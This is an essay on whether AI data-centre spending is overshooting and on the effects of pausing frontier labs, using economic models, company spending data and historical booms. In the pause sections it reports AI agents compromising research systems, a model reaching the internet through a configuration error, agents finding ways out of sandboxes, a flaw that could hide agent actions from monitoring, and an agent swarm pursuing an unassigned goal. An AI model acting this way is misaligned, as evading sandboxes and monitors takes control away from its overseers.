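Debt makes disappointing AI revenue more damaging. Suppose a company has borrowed $70 billion against chips that cost $100 billion. Its revenue falls short, and the lender demands repayment. The natural buyers of AI chips are other AI companies, whose revenue has also fallen short, so the chips sell for only $50 billion. The company fails and the lender loses $20 billion. If the company had borrowed only $20 billion, it could have repaid the loan by selling 40 percent of its chips. Each forced sale also lowers the price the next seller can get. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that losses from such sales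 grow with debt and that larger booms end in deeper busts.

Some of the financing is circular, as when a chipmaker invests in a company that buys its chips. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a source of sales. In a network analysis, Rungcharoenkitkul finds that one failure can spread through such links, especially when a few firms hold most of them. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua, so such links now reach the largest buyers as well as the labs.

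The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses a contest model to compare different levels of total AI capital spending between 2025 and 2030. The sector's net surplus, defined as revenue minus capital spending and debt service, shrinks as total spending rises. It can turn negative in a scenario where AI disappoints, with productivity half as high as expected and some of the financing unwinding. The BIS presents this scenario as an illustration and assigns it no probability.

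The net surplus in the annual report counts what users pay but not what they gain beyond the price, and including that gain reversed the conclusion in the four-company example. A ratio of 1.5 also gives no timing, since it is compatible both with chips that are busy for years at a low return and with chips that stand idle in 2028. The BIS notes that delay and rivalry can reinforce each other, because shortages may lead firms to sign long contracts for future capacity, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

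### Excess speed is a different quantity

The BIS treats overshoot as excess spending, whereas Gan treats it as excess speed, using the model of competing labs that produced the 18-month race and the 69-month alternative. Labs can't overbuild in Gan's model because each lab's compute doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do. They choose only what share of their compute goes to research that makes models more capable. Racing labs use 50 percent, while labs that followed a common rule would use 0.06 percent.

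The model compares labs acting together with racing labs by how large a cut in cumulative hazard, the added-up danger of catastrophe, they would need before accepting one more month of delay. Labs acting together would need a cut of 0.25 percentage points, which only makes up for getting their profits later. Racing labs would need 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each of three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The other 7.5 come from the contest, since arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating it by 2.5.

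Ignoring two-thirds of the hazard also triples the weight of every private reward for speed, so the two causes multiply each other. Labs would put 3.1 percent of their compute into research with the contest alone, 0.33 percent with the ignored hazard alone, and 50 percent with both. The contest's share of the added catastrophe risk therefore depends on which cause one removes first. Gan estimates that share at 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

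These shares are weak evidence that real labs race because of a contest. Gan assumed that racing labs use half their compute for research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race. Gan also left customers' payments out of the labs' objective, so the calculation cannot show whether the data centres will be profitable.

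An industry could build the right amount of compute and still use too much of it for research, or build far too much and still develop cautiously if most of the chips served customers. Poor returns on data centres would therefore support the BIS account but would be little evidence for or against Gan's.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Delay-driven overshoot | Contest-driven over-investment | Demand-led boom |
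|---|---|---|---|
| Use of capacity | Full at first, then idle when demand surprises and late orders arrive | Can stay full | Stays full |
| Rental prices for chips | High, then falling, then recovering | Too low to repay the investment | Rising while supply is short |
| Returns | Good before the glut and after it, poor in between | Poor year after year, even at full use | Good |
| Spending | Drops sharply, later rebounds | Stays high while firms still hope to win | Follows revenue |

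While orders are still growing, busy chips and high prices are consistent with a contest between firms, a demand-led boom or a delay-driven overshoot. Returns can distinguish a contest from a demand-led boom, but only once enough capacity has run for several years. Only a downturn can reveal a delay-driven overshoot. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, because a firm in a contest may also miscount what its rivals have ordered.

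### Spending and cash

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how the four largest spenders changed their budgets for 2026 during the year.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
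| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Between January and July, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each raised the midpoint of their forecast range for capital spending by 10 or 11 percent. Rivalry might explain such similar increases, but so might growing demand or higher component prices, which affect all three companies. Capital spending is measured in dollars, not computing power, and a shortage of memory chips raises the price of the same server. Separating these causes would require data on what the companies bought.

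Microsoft lowered its budget in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Spending can therefore fall because of a longer commitment lag even when demand is strong, so a cut does not always mean the boom is over.

SpaceX, a new buyer that has the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. The 2027 figure is larger than any of the four companies' budgets for 2026. A contest for a few dominant positions would probably attract large late entrants, but a company might also enter late and spend heavily because it foresaw strong demand.

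The cash left after capital spending has fallen quickly. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) adds Oracle to the four and finds that the five companies generated a record $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, 29 percent more than a year earlier. Their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, exceeding operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. In the third quarter, Amazon's capital spending was almost 80 percent above its operating cash flow, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over.

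A cash shortfall is poor evidence of a bad investment. Suppose a company spends 100 on data centres that return 30 a year for five years, starting the year after, or 150 in all. If it doubles its spending every year on the same terms, it spends 400 in the third year and takes in 90. Its shortfall grows every year, although every project makes money. Until spending growth slows, the shortfall can't be used to tell a profitable boom from an unprofitable one.

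### Revenue and returns

Cloud revenue is growing faster. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, grew 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter, up from growth of about 20 percent a year earlier. This fits a boom driven by demand and is hard to reconcile with an existing glut.

A rough calculation of returns is less reassuring. AWS's quarterly revenue is about $13 billion higher than a year ago, or $52 billion a year. Amazon's capital spending in 2025 was about $131 billion. If that spending produced all the growth, each dollar brought in about 40 cents of revenue a year, before electricity and staff costs. At that rate, revenue would take two and a half years to match the spending. The investment would do badly if the equipment lasted three years and fairly well if it lasted six. The 40-cent estimate could be too low, because some of the money went on warehouses, or too high, because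 some of the growth had nothing to do with new capacity.

Alphabet offers better evidence of a contest. According to Finance.ua, its managers conceded that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links. Alphabet may still be right to invest, because a rival's chatbot could otherwise take its users. But money a company spends to keep existing customers adds little to the industry's revenue, even if every chip is in use. The same is largely true of the last 200 units in the four-company example.

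CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost about $715 million on revenue of about $3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. It roughly broke even before its interest expense of some $840 million. CoreWeave said that customers wanted more capacity than it could supply, and it lowered its revenue forecast because a developer was late with a data centre. The contest explanation predicts losses even at a fully booked company. But CoreWeave was also paying for sites that had not yet opened, so its losses could shrink as those sites open. Another year or two of full operation at a steady size would be a much fairer test.

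### Rental prices and shortages

Chip rental rates are the closest thing to a market price for compute. Nvidia's H100, part of the Hopper generation that went on sale in 2022, was so scarce in 2023 that some customers paid around $8 an hour. By late 2024 many providers charged between $2 and $3, and in June 2025 AWS cut the price of its H100 servers by 44 percent. But by spring 2026, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, on-demand prices were rising even for Hopper chips, although Nvidia had since released a newer generation. In August, Khaleej Times' *Big investors hunt for tomorrow's AI winners as capex angst fades* (2026) described spot prices for scarce capacity as elevated.

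The shortage, fall in prices and recovery could be one full cycle caused by delivery delays, with orders from 2023 arriving in 2024 and 2025 and pushing rents down. But the big buyers kept raising their capital spending throughout, when a correction after an overshoot should have made them order less for a while. Part of the fall in prices came from ageing, since newer chips do more work per dollar, and the recovery may have come from new uses of AI that few people had predicted. The rise in the price of old chips is the most informative evidence because scarcity can explain it but ageing cannot.

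There are shortages throughout the supply chain. AI chips used 9 percent of the output of one of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips. Silicon Continent cites a forecast by SemiAnalysis that the share will reach 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Micron, which makes memory chips, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling to consumers to supply larger customers. These suppliers now depend so heavily on AI that a pause in orders would leave them with idle capacity.

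The large cloud companies publish no comparable figures on how busy their AI chips are. A cloud company could truthfully report that it had sold all its capacity while its customers had more than they could profitably use. Some rented chips may be idle, particularly if the customer's contract requires payment regardless, and others may be running a lab's own training jobs, which earn nothing yet. The revenue labs earn on each unit of compute they pay for would be better evidence of whether spending has overshot.

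### How long the chips last

Whether the investment pays off depends heavily on how long chips stay useful, and companies disagree about this. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. That month, Meta lengthened the accounting life of some servers to five and a half years.

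Spreading the cost of AI hardware over three years instead of six can turn a profit into a loss. More than half of AI capital spending goes on servers and specialised chips that become obsolete within a few years, according to The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*. Half of 2026's $730 billion is $365 billion, which costs $61 billion a year over six years or $122 billion a year over three. If companies assume six years and the chips last three, they overstate their early profits by $61 billion a year on 2026's purchases alone.

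A chip's useful life depends on the market as well as on the chip, so rising rents for Hopper chips don't settle the argument in favour of long lives. During a shortage, a four-year-old chip earns good money because nothing else is available. During a glut, owners switch off the oldest chips first, since they use the most electricity for the same work. A company that overbuilt would therefore also have to retire its chips sooner than it had assumed in its accounts.

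A glut of AI chips should at least clear quickly because the chips have short lives, but retirements would start slowly because fast growth leaves an industry with mostly new equipment. Suppose chips last five years and purchases have doubled annually, from 1 unit five years ago to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. If buying then stops, only 3 percent of the chips retire in the first year and 10 percent within two. Nearly half are gone within four years, and the rest retire in the fifth. Owners would then have to replace that last group at about the same time, which could start another boom even if demand had hardly changed.

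### Borrowing and the investors' mood

Early in 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) described a shift in AI funding from cash flow to debt. By July, the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* (2026) described the investment surge as increasingly debt-financed. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, and Alphabet raised $29 billion in debt and about $12.4 billion by selling shares.

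The five companies returned 9.3 percent of their operating cash to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, down from 27.4 percent a year earlier, and cut share buybacks by 83 percent, Murugaboopathy reports. Alphabet and Meta have bought back no shares this year. These cuts free up cash only once, so if capital spending keeps growing faster than cash flow, the companies will have to fund the next increase by borrowing or selling new shares, and lenders and investors can refuse. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters estimate that the large cloud companies will generate about $340 billion more operating cash in 2027 than in 2025, while their capital spending rises by about $534 billion.

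In a Bank of America survey of fund managers between 6 and 12 November 2026, 52 percent expected one of the major cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30 percent in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. A record net 38 percent thought companies were investing too much, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Says AI ‘Euphoria’ Is Over After Fund Managers Cut Tech Exposure*. The net share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark fell from 37 percent to 12 percent in a month, the biggest monthly drop since 2006.

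The survey is good evidence about the supply of money but weak evidence about the supply of compute. Fund managers see the same public accounts as everyone else, and a manager who thinks companies overinvest may be thinking of either rivalry between them or a future glut. Their views also change much faster than anyone can build a data centre. Technology shares fell in July on doubts about AI spending, recovered in August after strong results, and fell again in November. Only 3 percent of the managers predicted a recession within a year, the outcome that followed the earlier booms on the BIS's list.

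If the predicted cut happens, the reason for it will matter more than the cut itself. A company might cut spending because its chips are idle, its lenders want higher interest, or a contractor is late. Microsoft had already lowered its budget because of a late contractor before the survey began.

### Railways and fibre

The BIS compares AI with the canal, railway, electrification and dot-com booms, all of which began with a real technological breakthrough and ended in recession. Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* reports Rungcharoenkitkul's view that the AI race is on track to surpass such booms. AI spending is still smaller relative to the economy than Britain's railway investment, which peaked in 1847 at between 6 and 7 percent of national income. The four companies' 2026 budgets equal a little over 2 percent of American output.

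British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but construction peaked two years after the share price did. Investors had bought partly paid shares and had to keep paying instalments as the companies built. Purchase contracts could similarly sustain AI spending. Semiconductor shares fell 28 percent between early October and mid-November 2026, but spending could still rise well into 2027.

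The railways were also overbuilt in a way that delay cannot explain, with companies laying competing lines between the same towns. The economic historian Mark Casson estimated in *The World's First Railway System* (2009) that about 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have done the work of the 20,000 miles Britain had by the First World War, which means Britain had about 1.5 times as much as it needed. The match with the BIS figure is a coincidence. The excess lasted for decades while trains ran on the tracks, as we would expect if a contest between companies drove the over-investment.

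The US build-out of optical fibre was closer to a delay-driven overshoot. In the late 1990s, telecom executives repeated a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling roughly once a year. Over two years, traffic would grow about 160-fold at the claimed rate and fourfold at the real one. Companies laid cable to meet the claimed growth, several of them along the same routes, and by 2002 analysts estimated that the country was using less than 5 percent of its long-distance fibre. Prices collapsed, and WorldCom, one of the largest builders, went bankrupt.

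Fibre that sat idle after the telecom bust was eventually used, and Britain still uses much of its Victorian railway track. An AI chip loses most of its value after three idle years, although data-centre shells and power connections would hold theirs for longer, as The Economist points out. The companies spending on AI are also richer than most railway promoters or telecom start-ups were, and much of the money so far has come from their profits. An AI bust might therefore leave less behind than the earlier busts did. It might also do less damage to banks, although growing debt makes that less certain.

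### Today's shortage reflects last year's orders

A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to go from construction to revenue, according to John Lamb of the investment firm Capital Group, quoted in Khaleej Times. On that timing, the capacity that was scarce in the third quarter of 2026 came from spending in the first three quarters of 2025, when the four companies were spending at most $113 billion a quarter. The capacity they paid for in the third quarter of 2026, when they spent nearly twice as much, will not reach customers until late 2027 or early 2028. The present shortage is therefore evidence that the companies did not order too much in 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether they did in 2026.

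A single upswing also cannot show that spending follows a cycle. Large-scale AI spending has only risen since 2023, and it has come from the same few buyers every quarter, so even a complete set of accounts would provide only one case.

The first real test will come when the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 opens. If rents for older chips hold up but the owners still earn less than their cost of capital, that will favor the contest explanation over the delay explanation. If rents fall sharply and a large share of the chips goes unused, the companies ordered too much, and the next question will be whether they could have known. A financing squeeze could make either result harder to interpret. If lenders or shareholders forced spending down in 2027, later deliveries would fall, and a shortage or glut in 2029 would then be due as much to their decision as to any misjudgment by the AI companies.

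## Pausing a lab while its data centres keep growing

A lab can stop a training run in a day. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service (containers are sealed-off environments for running software) that its training depended on, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems. It could not have halted construction of a data centre that fast. The chips and buildings it received that summer came from projects begun in 2024 and 2025, and the pause in training did not delay them.

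Some researchers think it is dangerous to pause a lab while its data centres keep growing, because the lab can train on much more compute when it resumes, and capability may then jump instead of rising step by step. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) explains why this could be worse than not pausing. Safety researchers would have less time with the most capable models, and society would have less time to get used to each level of capability.

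If a lab's compute multiplies by G each year, a lab that pauses for P years resumes with G^P times as much. The table uses two growth rates. OpenAI's plans for data-centre power imply growth of about 74 percent a year, which understates the growth in compute because newer chips do more work per watt. In Gan's model, compute grows fourfold a year.

| Length of pause | Compute on resuming, at 74% a year | Compute on resuming, at fourfold a year |
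|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 2% more | 4% more |
| 39 days | 6% more | 16% more |
| 1 year | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 3.0 times | 16 times |

The stored compute makes the step from one model to the next larger, but it does not put the lab above its old trend, because the lab would have received the same chips without a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) sets out two cases. In one, the lab catches up with the curve it would have followed, and in the other, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind for good. The actual outcome is probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of the frontier's usual 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index comes from more compute and half from better methods, and a one-year pause stops all research. The lab would gain about 7 points from its first full-sized run after the pause, but it would still have to do the year of research it missed.

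### What the labs stopped in 2026

OpenAI held back training twice in 2026 and shelved a release. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's own *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Reuters reported the shelved release. Anthropic described its own pause in a post on 31 August.

| Lab | What it stopped | When | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
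| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after 20 July | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted under new security requirements |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
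| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | End date unclear |

The summer pause was narrow. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI said it was not pausing all research, training or customer products. Its posts mention only reinforcement learning, so it probably kept pre-training base models. The large run it restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, and GPT-6 Astra came out six days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the released model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

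The September pause was broader but shorter. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments, and they found several ways out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company restarted training and internal use after fixing the flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not checked the fixes.

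### Where the freed compute went

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that it had critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up for about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2 percent.

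The July shutdown, by contrast, affected every training run that relied on the container service, and total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Until 6 August, most of the chips running Astra-class experiments were testing safety and security improvements. The difference suggests that restricting one model moves compute elsewhere in the lab, while restricting the whole training system leaves some compute idle, at least for a time. The evidence is one company's figures for one kind of training, and the comparison after 7 August covers only one week.

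OpenAI says that researchers found other uses for the chips. It moved safety and alignment workloads into the new environments first, but it doesn't say how much of the shifted compute went to safety work. The company seems to have published no comparable details about the September pause.

### What rivals did

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 four days after OpenAI shut down its container service, and Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the September pause. It must have trained both models before it could have reacted to either event, so their timing is not evidence that it took advantage of OpenAI's difficulties. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and Luna while its frontier training was stopped, so a rival that watched only releases would not have noticed the pause.

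Anthropic slowed some of its training that summer. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had experienced incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic was therefore probably responding more to shared evidence of danger than to OpenAI's slowdown. There is no public sign that either lab made its pause conditional on the other's.

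A rival would have struggled to match these pauses anyway. OpenAI first described the two-week pause in detail on 18 August, when it was already over. A later pause lasted 11 days, and frontier training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October. A lab that had stopped at the same time and waited for the announcement would have paused for 33 days.

The delay in its release schedule does not seem to have set OpenAI back much. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and two earlier gaps between OpenAI's flagships were longer. At the frontier's usual pace, even a complete stop of 39 days would put a lab about 1.5 points behind on Epoch's index, which is half the margin of error on a single score. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show whether compute built up during a pause produces a jump in capability.

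The pause had no visible effect on compute orders. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed in September that the large companies were still investing heavily while their leaders endorsed a slower pace. The biggest cloud companies barely changed their budgets between July and October. An 11-day pause was unlikely to change contracts that run for years.

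### What could limit a jump

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes rules for the freed compute in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Labs would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Labs would have less reason to disguise capability research as safety research, since competitors would also benefit from the published results. Auditors inside the labs would check the allocations.

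A paused lab could earn revenue by using its chips to serve customers, then move them back to training soon after the pause ended. The AI Futures Project describes compute held away from capability work as "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed after several years. It worries less about a domestic slowdown, which it expects to last about a year at most.

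The rule limits a jump only while it stays in force, and compute growth gradually weakens its effect. If a lab had been spending half its compute on capability research, as racing labs do in Gan's model, a 5 percent limit would cut that compute to a tenth. If total compute grows fourfold a year, capability research compute returns to its old level after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project also assumes that safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which shortens the period to about 14 months.

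More hardware also can't make up for all the lost research. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a 2023 essay, argues that many research steps have to be done in sequence, so they may take a lab nearly as long after a pause as they would have before it. A pause would also reduce investment in research and draw fewer people into the field.

The essay's critics reply that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs. One commenter supposes that chips improve fourfold with each generation, so after a three-year pause and three generations the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. If algorithms improved as much and willingness to spend doubled every year, the next run would be effectively about 32,000 times larger. The commenter assumes that chipmakers and investors would carry on as they would have without a pause, which is the point in dispute. But OpenAI's experience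 supports the critics on research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, the month after the shutdown, helped by coding agents and more compute.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents an economic model of pacing in which no firm can go faster than full speed. This assumption rules out a jump after a pause, so a firm that stops alone for a year stays a year behind a rival that races. Stored compute would let a real lab recover some of that ground. A unilateral pause would therefore set the lab back less, but its return to full speed would be more dangerous.

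There is little historical evidence of large jumps after a pause. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause imposed from outside, followed by rapid catching up. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Cars with jet engines then raised it quickly for two years, without quite reaching the old trend. Racing cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the pause in record attempts did not slow their development. AI, however, is a major market for the chips it uses, so a long pause would reduce demand for them.

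Since AI Impacts made that argument, chipmakers have come to rely much more on AI sales, so a long pause would hurt them more. But their customers' long contracts would delay the fall in supply. Use of existing models might also keep demand for chips high even if no lab trained a better one.

Pauses also seldom end all at once. AI Impacts cites recombinant DNA experiments, which scientists suspended in 1974 and resumed under strict guidelines the following year. OpenAI's pauses ended similarly. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the inference compute it covers. If the same overhead applied to an entire training run, it would use up more compute than was added during a 39-day hold, even at fourfold annual growth.

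### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

In his September essay, Amodei asked for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

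Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to advance alignment. He wants models to reach those levels later, and says that pacing does not mean halting training. If the critical level is a year away at full speed, delaying it by one year means halving the pace, and delaying it by two means cutting the pace to a third.

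Supporters do not all have the same slowdown in mind. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed an open letter calling for tools to pace the frontier, said he wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's (thezvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, 2026). If AI is about to accelerate its own development, such a slowdown could use every data centre already on order, so no unused computing capacity would build up. Cutting the present pace to a third would be a very different policy.

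The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. Other critics fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. Amodei's self-interest does not make his account of the danger false, but it is a good reason not to let the labs set and check the pace themselves.

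Coordination faces legal and political obstacles too. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026), Altman said that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin work on safety, though shared safety standards are easier to defend than an agreed limit on speed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times saw the idea as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

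The hardest constraint is the time available. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses "burning a lead" to describe a developer slowing down without falling behind, and notes that this can last only as long as the lead does. Between American labs, a lead usually lasts weeks. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models. On that estimate, American restraint alone could provide at most the first of the one to two years Amodei requests, and the second would need China's cooperation.

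### Can a short slowdown change compute?

Suppose a lab orders 10 units of compute every quarter and each order takes six quarters to arrive. The lab then slows down for two quarters and orders nothing. Its compute still grows as planned throughout the slowdown. The missing deliveries leave a gap in the seventh and eighth quarters, counting from the start of the slowdown, which is a year after the lab has returned to full speed.

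If the slowdown lasts eight quarters and the lab stops ordering at the start, compute falls below the plan only in the last two quarters. In general, a slowdown of length S can reduce compute for at most S − L before it ends, where L is the commitment lag. If L is longer than S, the slowdown ends before compute is reduced at all. With a lag of one to two years, a slowdown of two years, Amodei's upper figure, would reduce compute for at most its final year.

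A lab can sometimes stop or delay new capacity by using a cancellation clause, as Anthropic could with SpaceX after early 2027, or by agreeing with a developer to open a site later. A government could also order companies to switch chips off. But for most capacity already under contract, a short slowdown can control only how labs use the chips. This is a good reason to limit that use, with auditors to check, instead of waiting for deliveries to fall.

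The contracts also create pressure to end a slowdown early. Anthropic must pay for most of its compute even during a slowdown, so it would need customers to use the chips it took off training. If demand is strong, revenue from those customers could pay for the pause and even justify new orders. But if demand is weak, every month of the pause adds to the losses and gives the lab a reason to resume before the safety work is finished.

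### One shock, three delays

The three delays can leave a lab responding to the same event for two years. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and plans to increase that by 74 percent a year, with new capacity arriving 18 months after each order. A rival then releases a model six points ahead of the frontier's trend, or about five months of normal progress. The numbers are illustrative.

| Time | What the lab does or learns | Delay involved |
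|---|---|---|
| Within 2 weeks | Cuts its prices | Almost none |
| Month 2 | Releases the next model it had in preparation, and orders 30 units more than planned in case the rival keeps pulling away | Release cycle |
| Month 4 | Sees the rival's next model, concludes that the lead was a one-off, and stops ordering for about two months | Deployment lag |
| Months 6 to 9 | Releases the first model it trained in response | Training time |
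| Month 20 | Receives the extra 30 units, which take it about 12 percent above its plan | Commitment lag |
| Month 24 | Is back on its plan, because the orders it skipped did not arrive | Commitment lag |

The extra compute arrives more than a year after the reason for it has gone. The excess lasts only about four months, because the lab discovered its mistake two months after ordering and then ordered less to compensate. If the lab had taken a year to discover the mistake, the excess would have lasted more than a year. When the excess appears depends on the commitment lag, but its duration depends largely on how long the lab takes to learn about the rival. This assumes that the lab takes existing orders into account when placing new ones and that demand keeps growing.

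Suppose that in month 12 the labs agree to slow down for a year. The extra units arrive eight months into the slowdown, when no lab is working at full speed. If the lab's skipped orders take effect on schedule, its compute is back at the planned level when the agreement ends, but that level has grown by 74 percent during the year. Nearly all the stored compute therefore comes from ordinary growth rather than from the mistaken order.

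A real slowdown beginning in early 2027 would face the same problem on a larger scale. Companies ordered much of the capacity due that year before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, when few of them expected to hold their models back.
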